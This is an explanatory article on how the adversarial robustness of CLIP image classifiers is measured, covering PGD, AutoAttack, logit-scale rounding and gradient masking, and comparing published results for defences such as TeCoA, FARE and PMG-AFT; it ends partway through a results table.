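# How the adversarial robustness of CLIP image classifiers is tested, and how test choices change the reported results

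## CLIP as a classifier, and what it means to attack it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that sorts images into categories by comparing them with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, and it can recognise categories without being given labelled examples of them. Like other neural networks, it can choose a wrong category when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Since 2022 researchers have published altered CLIP models that resist such changes better but are usually less accurate on ordinary images. The measured gain in resistance and loss in accuracy both depend on how hard the testers attacked the model, which images they used and how they worded the categories.

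### From a picture to a category

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on batches of N images with their N texts. Only N of the N × N possible pairings in a batch are real, and training adjusted the encoders to give those pairs a high cosine similarity and all others a low one. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

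Nothing in that procedure involves a fixed set of categories. To get a classifier, a user puts each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and runs the sentences through the text encoder. Each new image then goes through the image encoder, and the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image wins. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t₁ to t_K for the K sentences, the predicted category of an image x is

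argmaxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

In zero-shot classification, CLIP assigns an image to the class whose text description lies closest to it in the shared space, without training on the dataset being classified. OpenAI wrote in its *CLIP* announcement that a user could apply the model to any visual classification benchmark by providing the category names. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures it was trained on.

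A small example shows the arithmetic. The image is a photograph of a cat, there are three categories, and all the similarities are invented.

| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a cat | 0.27 | 27 | 95% |
| A photo of a dog | 0.24 | 24 | 5% |
| A photo of a lorry | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

The factor of 100 is the logit scale, a number that CLIP learned in training. CLIP multiplies similarities by this number before converting them into probabilities. The scale does not change which category scores highest, but it turns a similarity gap of 0.03 into near certainty.

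The sentences are part of this classifier, just as the weights are. Replacing "lorry" with "lynx" may change the answer for the same photograph, even though the weights of both networks stay the same. Any accuracy figure for CLIP is therefore specific to a particular list of categories in a particular wording.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. In the usual threat model for CLIP classifiers, the attacker can change the image but not the category sentences. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. An image z is adversarial for an image x of category y if CLIP assigns z to a category other than y, no pixel value in z differs from its counterpart in x by more than a limit ε, called the radius, and z is still a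 valid image.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers write the radius as a fraction of 255. At 1/255 the attacker may move each value up or down by one step. Each change is tiny, but a typical CLIP input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker chooses the direction separately for all 150,528 values. In the invented example, the attacker only needs to close a gap of 0.03. If the similarity to "cat" falls to 0.24 and the similarity to "dog" rises to 0.26, CLIP classifies the image as "dog" with a probability of about 88%. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes at 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and think that a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255.

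Most tests also give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights and of the sentences, so that the attacker can calculate which way to nudge each pixel. This is the right assumption for a test, even though few real attackers know that much, because a weaker attacker can make a model look far safer than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues showed this with LLaVA, a system that describes pictures in words and uses CLIP's image encoder to process them. They gave LLaVA a hardened CLIP encoder and tested it on adversarial pictures, at a radius of 4/255, that they had built against a different system, OpenFlamingo. LLaVA scored 108.8 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, which is about what it scored on unaltered pictures (102.4). When they attacked the same hardened LLaVA directly at the same radius, the score fell to 40.9.

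Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. This is an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might cause the model to misclassify more images. The attacker may leave an image unaltered, so a model's robust accuracy should not exceed its clean accuracy on the same images.

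Robust accuracy should not exceed clean accuracy, so comparing the two can reveal errors in published tables. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 53.68% for one fine-tuned model on PCAM, a set of medical images, but a clean accuracy of only 37.89%. The clean figure was probably copied by mistake from the neighbouring column, which has an identical entry, because the printed average of 46.99% is correct only if the PCAM entry is about 54%. This doesn't change the paper's conclusions, but anyone who reuses the clean PCAM figure will repeat the error.

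For undefended CLIP, the original model with no protection added, clean accuracy is far higher than robust accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues tested a large version (ViT-L/14) on 13 datasets other than ImageNet and found average accuracies of 73.1% clean and 0.0% robust at 2/255. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, tested a smaller version (ViT-B/32) on 16 datasets, including ImageNet, and measured 65.6% and 0.35%. Fu's survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that even at 1/255, half that radius, CLIP's accuracy on photographs of pets drops from 87.4% to 1.0%.

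### Training on attacked images

The most common remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, in which researchers continue CLIP's training on images that they have attacked. Formally it is a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of the average, over training images x with label y, of [ max over z within ε of x of L(θ; z, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights of the image encoder, and L is the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the altered image z, within the radius, that gives the current model the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of adjusting the weights to lower the loss on those images. For each batch, the software generates new adversarial images against the current model, then updates the weights. Researchers can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with projected gradient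 descent (PGD), an attack that takes a few small steps along the gradient and stays within the radius.

In the methods that matter most here, the text encoder stays frozen and only the image encoder changes. That makes the procedure cheap. Schlarmann and colleagues put the cost of their fine-tuning at about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. It also makes the procedure risky, since the fine-tuning data cover a tiny part of what the original 400 million pairs covered. Researchers fine-tune on one dataset, commonly ImageNet, and then test on others without further training. Only the results on those other datasets are zero-shot in the strict sense. (Another family of defences leaves the weights as they are and alters the image or the prediction when the model is in use.)

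Most of the scores that later work quotes come from three fine-tuning methods. Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the first, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It trains the image encoder to place each attacked image near the sentence for its correct category and away from the sentences for other categories. According to the abstract, TeCoA improves robustness over CLIP by an average of more than 31 points.

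Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) in 2024. It trains without labels or text. Its loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

Wang and colleagues' PMG-AFT (Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning) keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms. The first penalises differences between the new model's predictions and the original CLIP's predictions on the same attacked images. The second penalises differences between the new model's predictions on an attacked image and on its clean version.

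FARE is motivated by an objection to TeCoA. TeCoA fits the image encoder only to the sentences for the ImageNet categories, so embeddings can shift badly for other categories. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any sentence, fine-tuning changes an image's cosine similarity to that sentence by at most twice the distance between the new and old embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. In the invented example, where "cat" led "dog" by 0.03, "cat" stays ahead if this bound is below 0.015, because the gap then shrinks by less than 0.03. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the distance will be small after training, but it explains why keeping it small protects categories that weren't used in training.

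Cui and colleagues argue that FARE's kind of loss penalizes shifts in every direction equally, although only some directions separate one sentence from another. A loss on predictions, like the one in PMG-AFT, focuses on those directions, but only for the sentences in the training list. Their method, TRAG, tries to address both weaknesses.

A small number after a method's name gives the radius used in training. TeCoA2 is TeCoA trained at 2/255, and FARE4 is FARE trained at 4/255. The test radius can be different, and FARE2 is commonly tested at 4/255.

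### What robustness costs, and who is measuring

Robust models pay for their resistance with clean accuracy. This loss is the clean-robust tradeoff, and it is plain in the averages that Schlarmann and colleagues report for ViT-L/14 on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
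| TeCoA2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

For both methods, training at the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by about six points and raises robust accuracy at 4/255. FARE4 does better than TeCoA4 in all three columns, so some of the accuracy TeCoA loses is due to the method and isn't necessary for robustness. The training objective also affects the tradeoff. When Wang and colleagues added the first of their two extra terms to TeCoA's loss, average clean accuracy rose from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy from 27.0% to 28.4%. The second term then raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

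Published results disagree on how much clean accuracy falls as the radius grows. Wang and colleagues raised the radius of PMG-AFT from 1/255 to 4/255, for both training and testing, and wrote that clean accuracy was "almost unaffected". Cui and colleagues ran PMG-AFT over the same range and saw average clean accuracy fall from 59.6% to 42.0%. Both results could be correct, because the setups differed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested on a handful of datasets, while Cui and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and averaged over 16. It is therefore unclear how much of the reported gains and losses comes from the models and how much from the tests.

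This is still a current question because new methods are compared with older ones. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE as baselines, as did Cui and colleagues in October 2026. The baselines have changed, however. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, the original TeCoA training used a two-step attack at 1/255, but the paper compares against a TeCoA retrained with the stronger settings of Schlarmann and colleagues. *AGFT* (2026), an earlier method from Cui's group, retuned PMG-AFT's learning rate before comparing because it found the default settings, which Wang and colleagues had developed on a smaller dataset, doubtful for ImageNet. Both adjustments are fair to the older methods, but they mean that "TeCoA" or "PMG-AFT" in a recent table may be a different network from the original.

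## What a failed attack proves

A model's true robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it classifies correctly in every allowed version. There are too many versions to check them all. At 1/255, each of the 150,528 pixel values can stay where it is or move one step up or down, which gives up to 3^150,528 images, a number with about 71,800 digits. An attack searches this set and returns one candidate. If the model misclassifies it, the model is not robust on that photograph at that radius. Otherwise, the tester learns only that this search, with these settings, found no adversarial image.

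That is why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. The images that an attack breaks are a subset of the images that some attack could break, so

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy,

and the two are equal only if the attack found an adversarial image for every photograph that has one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out the asymmetry: an attacker needs one way round a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The 0.0% that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for undefended CLIP is as good as final, since no attack can push it lower. Their 45.9% for FARE4 at 2/255 means "at most 45.9%".

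Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and the gap between the two differs from model to model, so a better attack can reverse a ranking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under one gradient attack, a network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy and a network by Carmon and colleagues kept 61.74%, at practically the same perturbation radius. After Croce and Hein added three more attacks, accuracy fell to 40.22% for the Atzmon network and 59.53% for the Carmon network.

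A lower bound needs a proof. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe one method, randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image and takes the class that the classifier picks most often. If that class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than

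R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The guarantee applies to the noisy classifier and holds with high probability. R is also a Euclidean length. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1/255 in all 150,528 values has a length of about 1.52, so R must be at least that large to cover the smallest radius in common use for CLIP.

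When robust accuracy has both a proven lower bound and an upper bound from attacks, the two can be close together. Croce and Hein report that a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks lowered the measured figure to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. The network's developers had originally reported 96.38%.

### Two checks that need no attack

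Robust accuracy should not exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker may leave an image unaltered. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation radius, because any adversarial image allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255.

Measured figures can break both rules because of misprints, as in the PCAM entry in Wang and colleagues' table, or because clean and attacked accuracy were measured on different samples. In *Robust CLIP*, FARE4 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at both radii. The samples probably differed here, as they did in the same paper's captioning tests, where Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 random images but measured clean performance on all of them. Near 50%, a sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a violation of 0.2 points is noise.

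If accuracy on the same images rises by several points when the perturbation limit increases, the attack is failing. A tester can prevent such rises by counting every image the model misclassifies without an attack as a failure, and by reusing at 4/255 any successful perturbations found at 2/255. This is good practice because it tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, but it also hides evidence that the attack is failing, so the raw figures are worth keeping.

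### PGD, one step at a time

PGD is the workhorse of this field. For an image x with correct class y and radius ε, it runs as follows.

1. Add random noise of up to ±ε to every pixel value. This is the random start.
2. Run the altered image through the model and compute the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
3. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient, which holds one number per pixel value and gives the direction in which that value must move to raise the loss.
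4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α in that direction.
5. Clip each value back into the range from x − ε to x + ε, and into the range of valid pixel values. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, k times in all for PGD-k.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. With a radius of 4/255, a pixel with the value 100 can be changed to anything from 96 to 104. If the random start puts that pixel at 102.6, the step size is 1/255 and the gradient is positive in the next two rounds, the pixel moves to 103.6 and then to 104.6, which the projection cuts back to 104. A pixel that began at 253 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value.

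The sign in the formula keeps the direction of the gradient for each pixel and discards its size. Yan and Yin explain that over a short distance the loss is roughly a straight line in each pixel value, so the best use of a per-pixel limit is to move every pixel the full distance. The fast gradient sign method does this once, with a step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient along the way, because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as the image changes. The loss also has many local peaks, so the result can depend on the random start. Testers often repeat the attack from several starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

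The number of steps is a poor guide to the strength of a PGD attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, and the loss flattened out early, at a level that depended on the step size. They name three weaknesses: the step size is fixed, the attack doesn't adapt to the number of steps left, and it doesn't adapt when progress stops.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, leaves the tester only the number of steps to choose. It begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and adds momentum, so each move keeps a quarter of the previous one. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93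 and 99. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far, so it shifts from exploring to refining. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using cross-entropy, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. Most of the exceptions were networks where only the crudest step size worked, which suggests their gradients carried little information.

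### How the logit scale can weaken the attack

A better step size doesn't help if the loss points the wrong way. Write z₁ to z_K for the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. In CLIP they are the cosine similarities times the logit scale of about 100. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over all wrong classes i.

A step along the cross-entropy gradient lowers the correct class's score with weight 1 − p_y and raises each wrong class's score with weight p_i, where p is the softmax probability. Both weights depend on the logit scale, and a scale that is too high or too low can make them less useful for finding an attack.

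Suppose there are two classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right sentence and 0.12 to the wrong one. With the scale of 100, the logits are 30 and 12, so the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁸, or 0.000000015. The right class's probability, p_y, is 1 minus that. Single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, can't store this value because its numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. The computer rounds p_y to exactly 1, so 1 − p_y becomes exactly 0 and the first term of the gradient vanishes. The second term remains nonzero because single precision can store very small numbers near 0, and its size doesn't matter because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

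The attack still pushes the image towards "dog" but no longer pushes it away from "cat". Both prompts begin with "a photo of a", so a step that raises the image's similarity to one may well raise its similarity to the other. With two classes, the push away from "cat" disappears when the similarity gap exceeds about 0.173. The full gradient returns once the attack narrows the gap below that, so the problem mostly affects the early steps and weakens a ten-step attack more than a hundred-step one. Having more classes also reduces the problem. If 999 wrong classes all had a similarity of 0.12, their probabilities would add up to about 0.000015, which single precision can distinguish from zero.

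Half precision, a 16-bit format that saves time and memory, loses these terms at much smaller similarity gaps. By the same arithmetic, the first term disappears at a gap of about 0.083, and the second rounds to zero at 0.173. The gradient and its sign are then zero everywhere, so the attack never leaves its starting point. In their attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and colleagues used half precision only to break the easy images, then attacked the remaining ones in single precision, which they describe as stronger but more computationally demanding.

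Croce and Hein had traced this fault in ordinary classifiers. For the network by Atzmon and colleagues, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD had almost no effect. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on this network. A 100-step attack with plain cross-entropy left it at 79.12% accuracy, while the same attack with rescaled logits left it at 40.12%, close to the 39.77% from a far longer ensemble of attacks. Rescaling lowered the accuracy of most other CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison by only one to four points, so the fault is usually small but can occasionally be very large. For CLIP in single precision,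 a complete loss of the gradient would need a similarity gap of nearly 0.9.

Yu and colleagues also derive the logit multiplier that minimizes rounding error. They set it to t divided by the gap between the two highest logits, and recompute the best t before each step. For two classes, their condition reduces to t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, which gives t ≈ 1.28. If the two similarities are 0.30 and 0.12, the multiplier should be about 7, whereas CLIP uses 100.

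Leaving out the scale causes the opposite problem, which gets worse as the number of classes grows. For example, with 1,000 classes, an image's similarity might be 0.30 to the right class, 0.28 to the closest wrong class and 0.12 to each of the other 998. The table shows the probabilities, which are also the weights in the gradient.

| Class | Probability with scale 100 | Probability with no scale |
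|---|---|---|
| Right class (0.30) | 88% | 0.12% |
| Nearest rival (0.28) | 12% | 0.12% |
| The other 998 together (0.12 each) | 0.001% | 99.8% |

With the scale, almost all of the upward push goes to the nearest rival, which needs to gain only 0.02. Without it, the probabilities are nearly equal, so the rival gets about a thousandth of the push and the rest goes to 998 classes that have almost no chance of winning. The attack still pushes away from the right class, but it uses its small pixel budget to move the image towards the average of all the sentences.

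The factor of 100 is easy to leave out by mistake. *Robust CLIP* defines CLIP's logits as cosine similarities and writes TeCoA's loss in terms of them, without the factor. The paper's code may still have included it, but a reader who implements the printed formula will get the unscaled attack.

### A loss that does not depend on the scale

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the predicted class, so a good attack loss should not depend on their scale either. The older Carlini–Wagner loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. But it scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still mask its gradient.

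They therefore divided the gap by another gap. With π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on for the classes in descending order of their logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃).

Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change it either, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. For the cat photograph with similarities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20, the loss is −0.03/0.07, or −0.43, with or without the logit scale. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and turns positive when the model is wrong. The denominator steers the attack towards raising the second-highest logit away from the third and closer to the highest.

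The targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2).

A targeted attack needs a different denominator in the loss. If the target were the third-ranked class, the untargeted denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein run the targeted attack nine times per image, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, because the runner-up on the clean image isn't always the easiest class to reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the measured robust accuracy from 49.40% to 37.54%.

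In their zero-shot tests, Schlarmann and colleagues ran APGD with both the cross-entropy loss and the targeted loss, and noted that Mao and colleagues had used the weaker untargeted attack. Because Schlarmann and colleagues included the targeted loss, their robust accuracies don't depend on how the cross-entropy attack handled the logit scale.

DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four. PCAM has only two, so a tester who includes it has to use another loss there. DLR also uses only a few of the logits, which Yu and colleagues see as a possible weakness. On the network with the vanishing gradients, their untargeted DLR attack lowered accuracy to 45.10%, while the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered it to 40.07%.

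### Four attacks, one success

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's attempt at a standard test that leaves the tester nothing to tune. It runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps;
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine target classes;
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary attack), for 100 steps against each of nine target classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model.

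FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, whereas PGD fixes the radius and maximises a loss. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class by a flat surface and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the final change fits within the radius. FAB uses gradients of the logits but not probabilities, which makes it less sensitive to the faults of cross-entropy. The original version followed the boundaries with all other classes at once, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

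Square uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, checks the model's output scores, and keeps a change if it helps the attack. Yan and Yin class it as a score-based black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees the scores but not the weights. It is usually weaker than the other attacks when gradients are informative, but it may be the only one that works when they are not.

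AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Each attack gives a valid upper bound on robustness for every image, so the tester may take the lowest. Croce and Hein tested a network by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps abruptly with tiny changes in the input. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%. APGD reduced this to 39.99% with the cross-entropy loss and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss, while FAB broke no images. Square reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because APGD broke some images that Square did not.

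With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square alone reduced the same network's accuracy even further, to 8.0% on 500 images. Croce and Hein accordingly present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Such a test was badly needed, since 48 of the 49 deterministic networks they tested scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. Testing an image that survives the whole procedure takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, so many CLIP papers run only part of it or use few images.

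### Gradient masking and how to look for it

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial images exist for a model but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues made it a central concern in 2018, when they examined nine defences from one year's papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

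"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. Gradients can be shattered, because the defence uses a step that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. They can be random, because the defence adds noise, so the attacker has to average over many random draws. They can also vanish or explode, typically because the defence passes an image through a long loop of calculations. The rounding fault at CLIP's logit scale is a form of numerical instability, but it comes from the tester's choice of loss and number format, so it can occur even in an ordinary model.

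Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, each of them something that should not happen if the gradient attack works.

| Symptom | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack breaks more images than a many-step attack | Many small steps can follow the loss more closely than one large step |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows everything the other knows, and more |
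| An attack with no limit on the radius leaves some images unbroken | Without a limit, robust accuracy should be 0% |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none | Following the gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger radius breaks no more images | The larger set contains the smaller one and much besides |

Testing an attack at a large radius can show that it is broken. At 128/255, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey image. The model must give that image a single label, so with 1,000 equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 0.1%. A measured robust accuracy of 20% at this radius therefore means the attack is broken, whatever the model.

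Testers rely on three checks. They increase the number of steps until the result stops changing, enlarge the radius until accuracy reaches zero, and add an attack that needs no gradients. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA, with its original undefended CLIP encoder, write a sentence of their choosing at a radius of 2/255. The attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all cases with 10,000, so a 500-step test would have made an undefended model appear to resist about 40% of attacks. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. APGD with cross-entropy only lowered its accuracy to 89.48%, while the gradient-free Square attack, which uses far less information about the network, lowered it to 35.82%. The targeted DLR attack then reduced it to zero.

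Croce and Hein also counted the gradient entries that were exactly zero. This check takes little compute and catches the total failure in half precision. It would miss the partial failure in single precision, where the part of the gradient that pushes towards the wrong class remains and the gradient looks normal. For CLIP, it is safer to run the attack with a second loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, because a large drop in robust accuracy from cross-entropy to DLR reveals both kinds of failure.

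None of these checks can prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five symptoms might not cover every case of gradient masking, but other researchers then used the list as if it did. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which focuses on defences that inject random noise into the network. They argue that the five symptoms do not describe all existing cases, so even if a defence shows none of them, its score may still be due to masked gradients.

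## The same model under weak and strong attacks

The effect of an attack is easiest to see when the network, datasets and radius stay the same. Wang and colleagues published such a comparison for their method, PMG-AFT, in two tables. They fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on TinyImageNet and tested it on 16 datasets at a radius of 1/255, once with PGD-10 and once with the standard version of AutoAttack.

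| Model | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 17.38% | 1.74% | 15.64 |
| TeCoA | 26.96% | 10.33% | 16.63 |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% | 14.04 |

The models rank in the same order under both attacks, and PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grew from 4.99 points under PGD-10 to 7.58 under AutoAttack. But PGD-10 overstated how robust the models are, which matters to a user. PMG-AFT classified about a third of the images correctly under PGD-10 and little more than a sixth under AutoAttack.

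Undefended CLIP is a useful control in such tables. Its true robust accuracy is close to zero, so any accuracy it keeps shows how far the attack falls short. PGD-10 left it at 67.77% on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and at 42.18% on CIFAR-10. TeCoA scored 40.82% on CIFAR-10. Taken literally, these figures would mean that adversarial fine-tuning had made CLIP slightly less robust there. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA scored 9.96% and undefended CLIP 8.98%.

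Gaps of one or two points on a single dataset mean little in these tables. The 18 scores for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (three models, two attacks) all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 512, although the full test sets contain 8,000 or 10,000 images, so Wang and colleagues probably tested on samples of 512. At 40% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about two points. Averaging over 16 datasets reduces the error to about half a point, so PMG-AFT's lead of 7.58 points is too large to be explained by sampling error.

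### Why PGD-10 broke so few images

PGD-10 could have been too weak because it took too few steps, used a poor step size, left out the logit scale or lost part of the gradient to rounding. Wang and colleagues give no step size for the attack, so we can't tell from the paper alone which of these causes applied. All four remain hypotheses until someone reruns the released code with one change at a time, but the printed equations and the scores on individual datasets make some of them unlikely.

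The printed PGD formula adds the gradient to the image without applying the sign function. If moving every pixel value by 1/255 in its best direction changes a similarity by 0.1, the average size of a gradient entry is about 0.00017. With a step size of 1/255, the printed formula would then move a typical pixel by 0.00017 of one brightness level per step, and ten steps would leave the image almost unchanged. Yet PGD-10 cut undefended CLIP's accuracy from 56.03% to 0.39% on TinyImageNet. The formula probably omits the sign function by mistake, unless the step size was enormous.

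The printed softmax also lacks the logit scale. If the code lacked it too, the attack should have been weakest on datasets with many classes, where the unscaled loss spreads its push over all the wrong classes. With two classes the scale makes no difference. Since 1 − p_y then equals the probability of the wrong class, the gradient is

∇L = p_wrong · (∇z_wrong − ∇z_y),

and the scale changes its size but not its sign. The scores show nearly the opposite pattern. Undefended CLIP kept almost nothing on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 6.09% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. On PCAM, which has two, it kept 51.61% out of a clean accuracy of 53.40%. A missing scale may have contributed, but it can't be the main cause.

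Rounding is a better explanation because it does the most damage when a model is very sure of its answer and there are few classes, as with CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It also fits EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten categories, where CLIP is much less accurate and PGD-10 cut its accuracy from 50.84% to 3.84%. But it doesn't explain PCAM, where CLIP barely beats guessing and its similarity gaps are presumably small.

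The effect of the number of steps is easier to check, because Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked the same kind of models with PGD-100 on the same 16 datasets. Undefended CLIP averaged 3.46%, compared with 17.38% under PGD-10, so too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, could account for much of its inflated score. But PMG-AFT still scored 31.63% after 100 steps, almost the same as Wang and colleagues measured after ten. Lu and colleagues exposed its weakness only when they changed the loss.

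### A ranking that reverses

Lu and colleagues compared seven models under PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack, all at 1/255. CW here most likely means a 100-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Except for undefended CLIP, every model was a ViT-B/32 that they had fine-tuned on TinyImageNet with a two-step attack.

Their own method, UCAT (Uncertainty-Calibrated Adversarial fine-Tuning), penalises the model when an attack changes how sure it is or shifts the balance between the categories. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) proposed TGA-ZSR in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. It trains the model to match the same parts of an image to the text whether or not the image has been attacked. Comp-TGA is a later variant of TGA-ZSR.

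| Model | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 64.45% | 3.46% | 4.06% | 0.51% |
| TeCoA | 43.83% | 29.86% | 29.25% | 28.74% |
| FARE | 53.00% | 12.81% | 12.64% | 2.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.72% | 31.63% | 22.25% | 17.88% |
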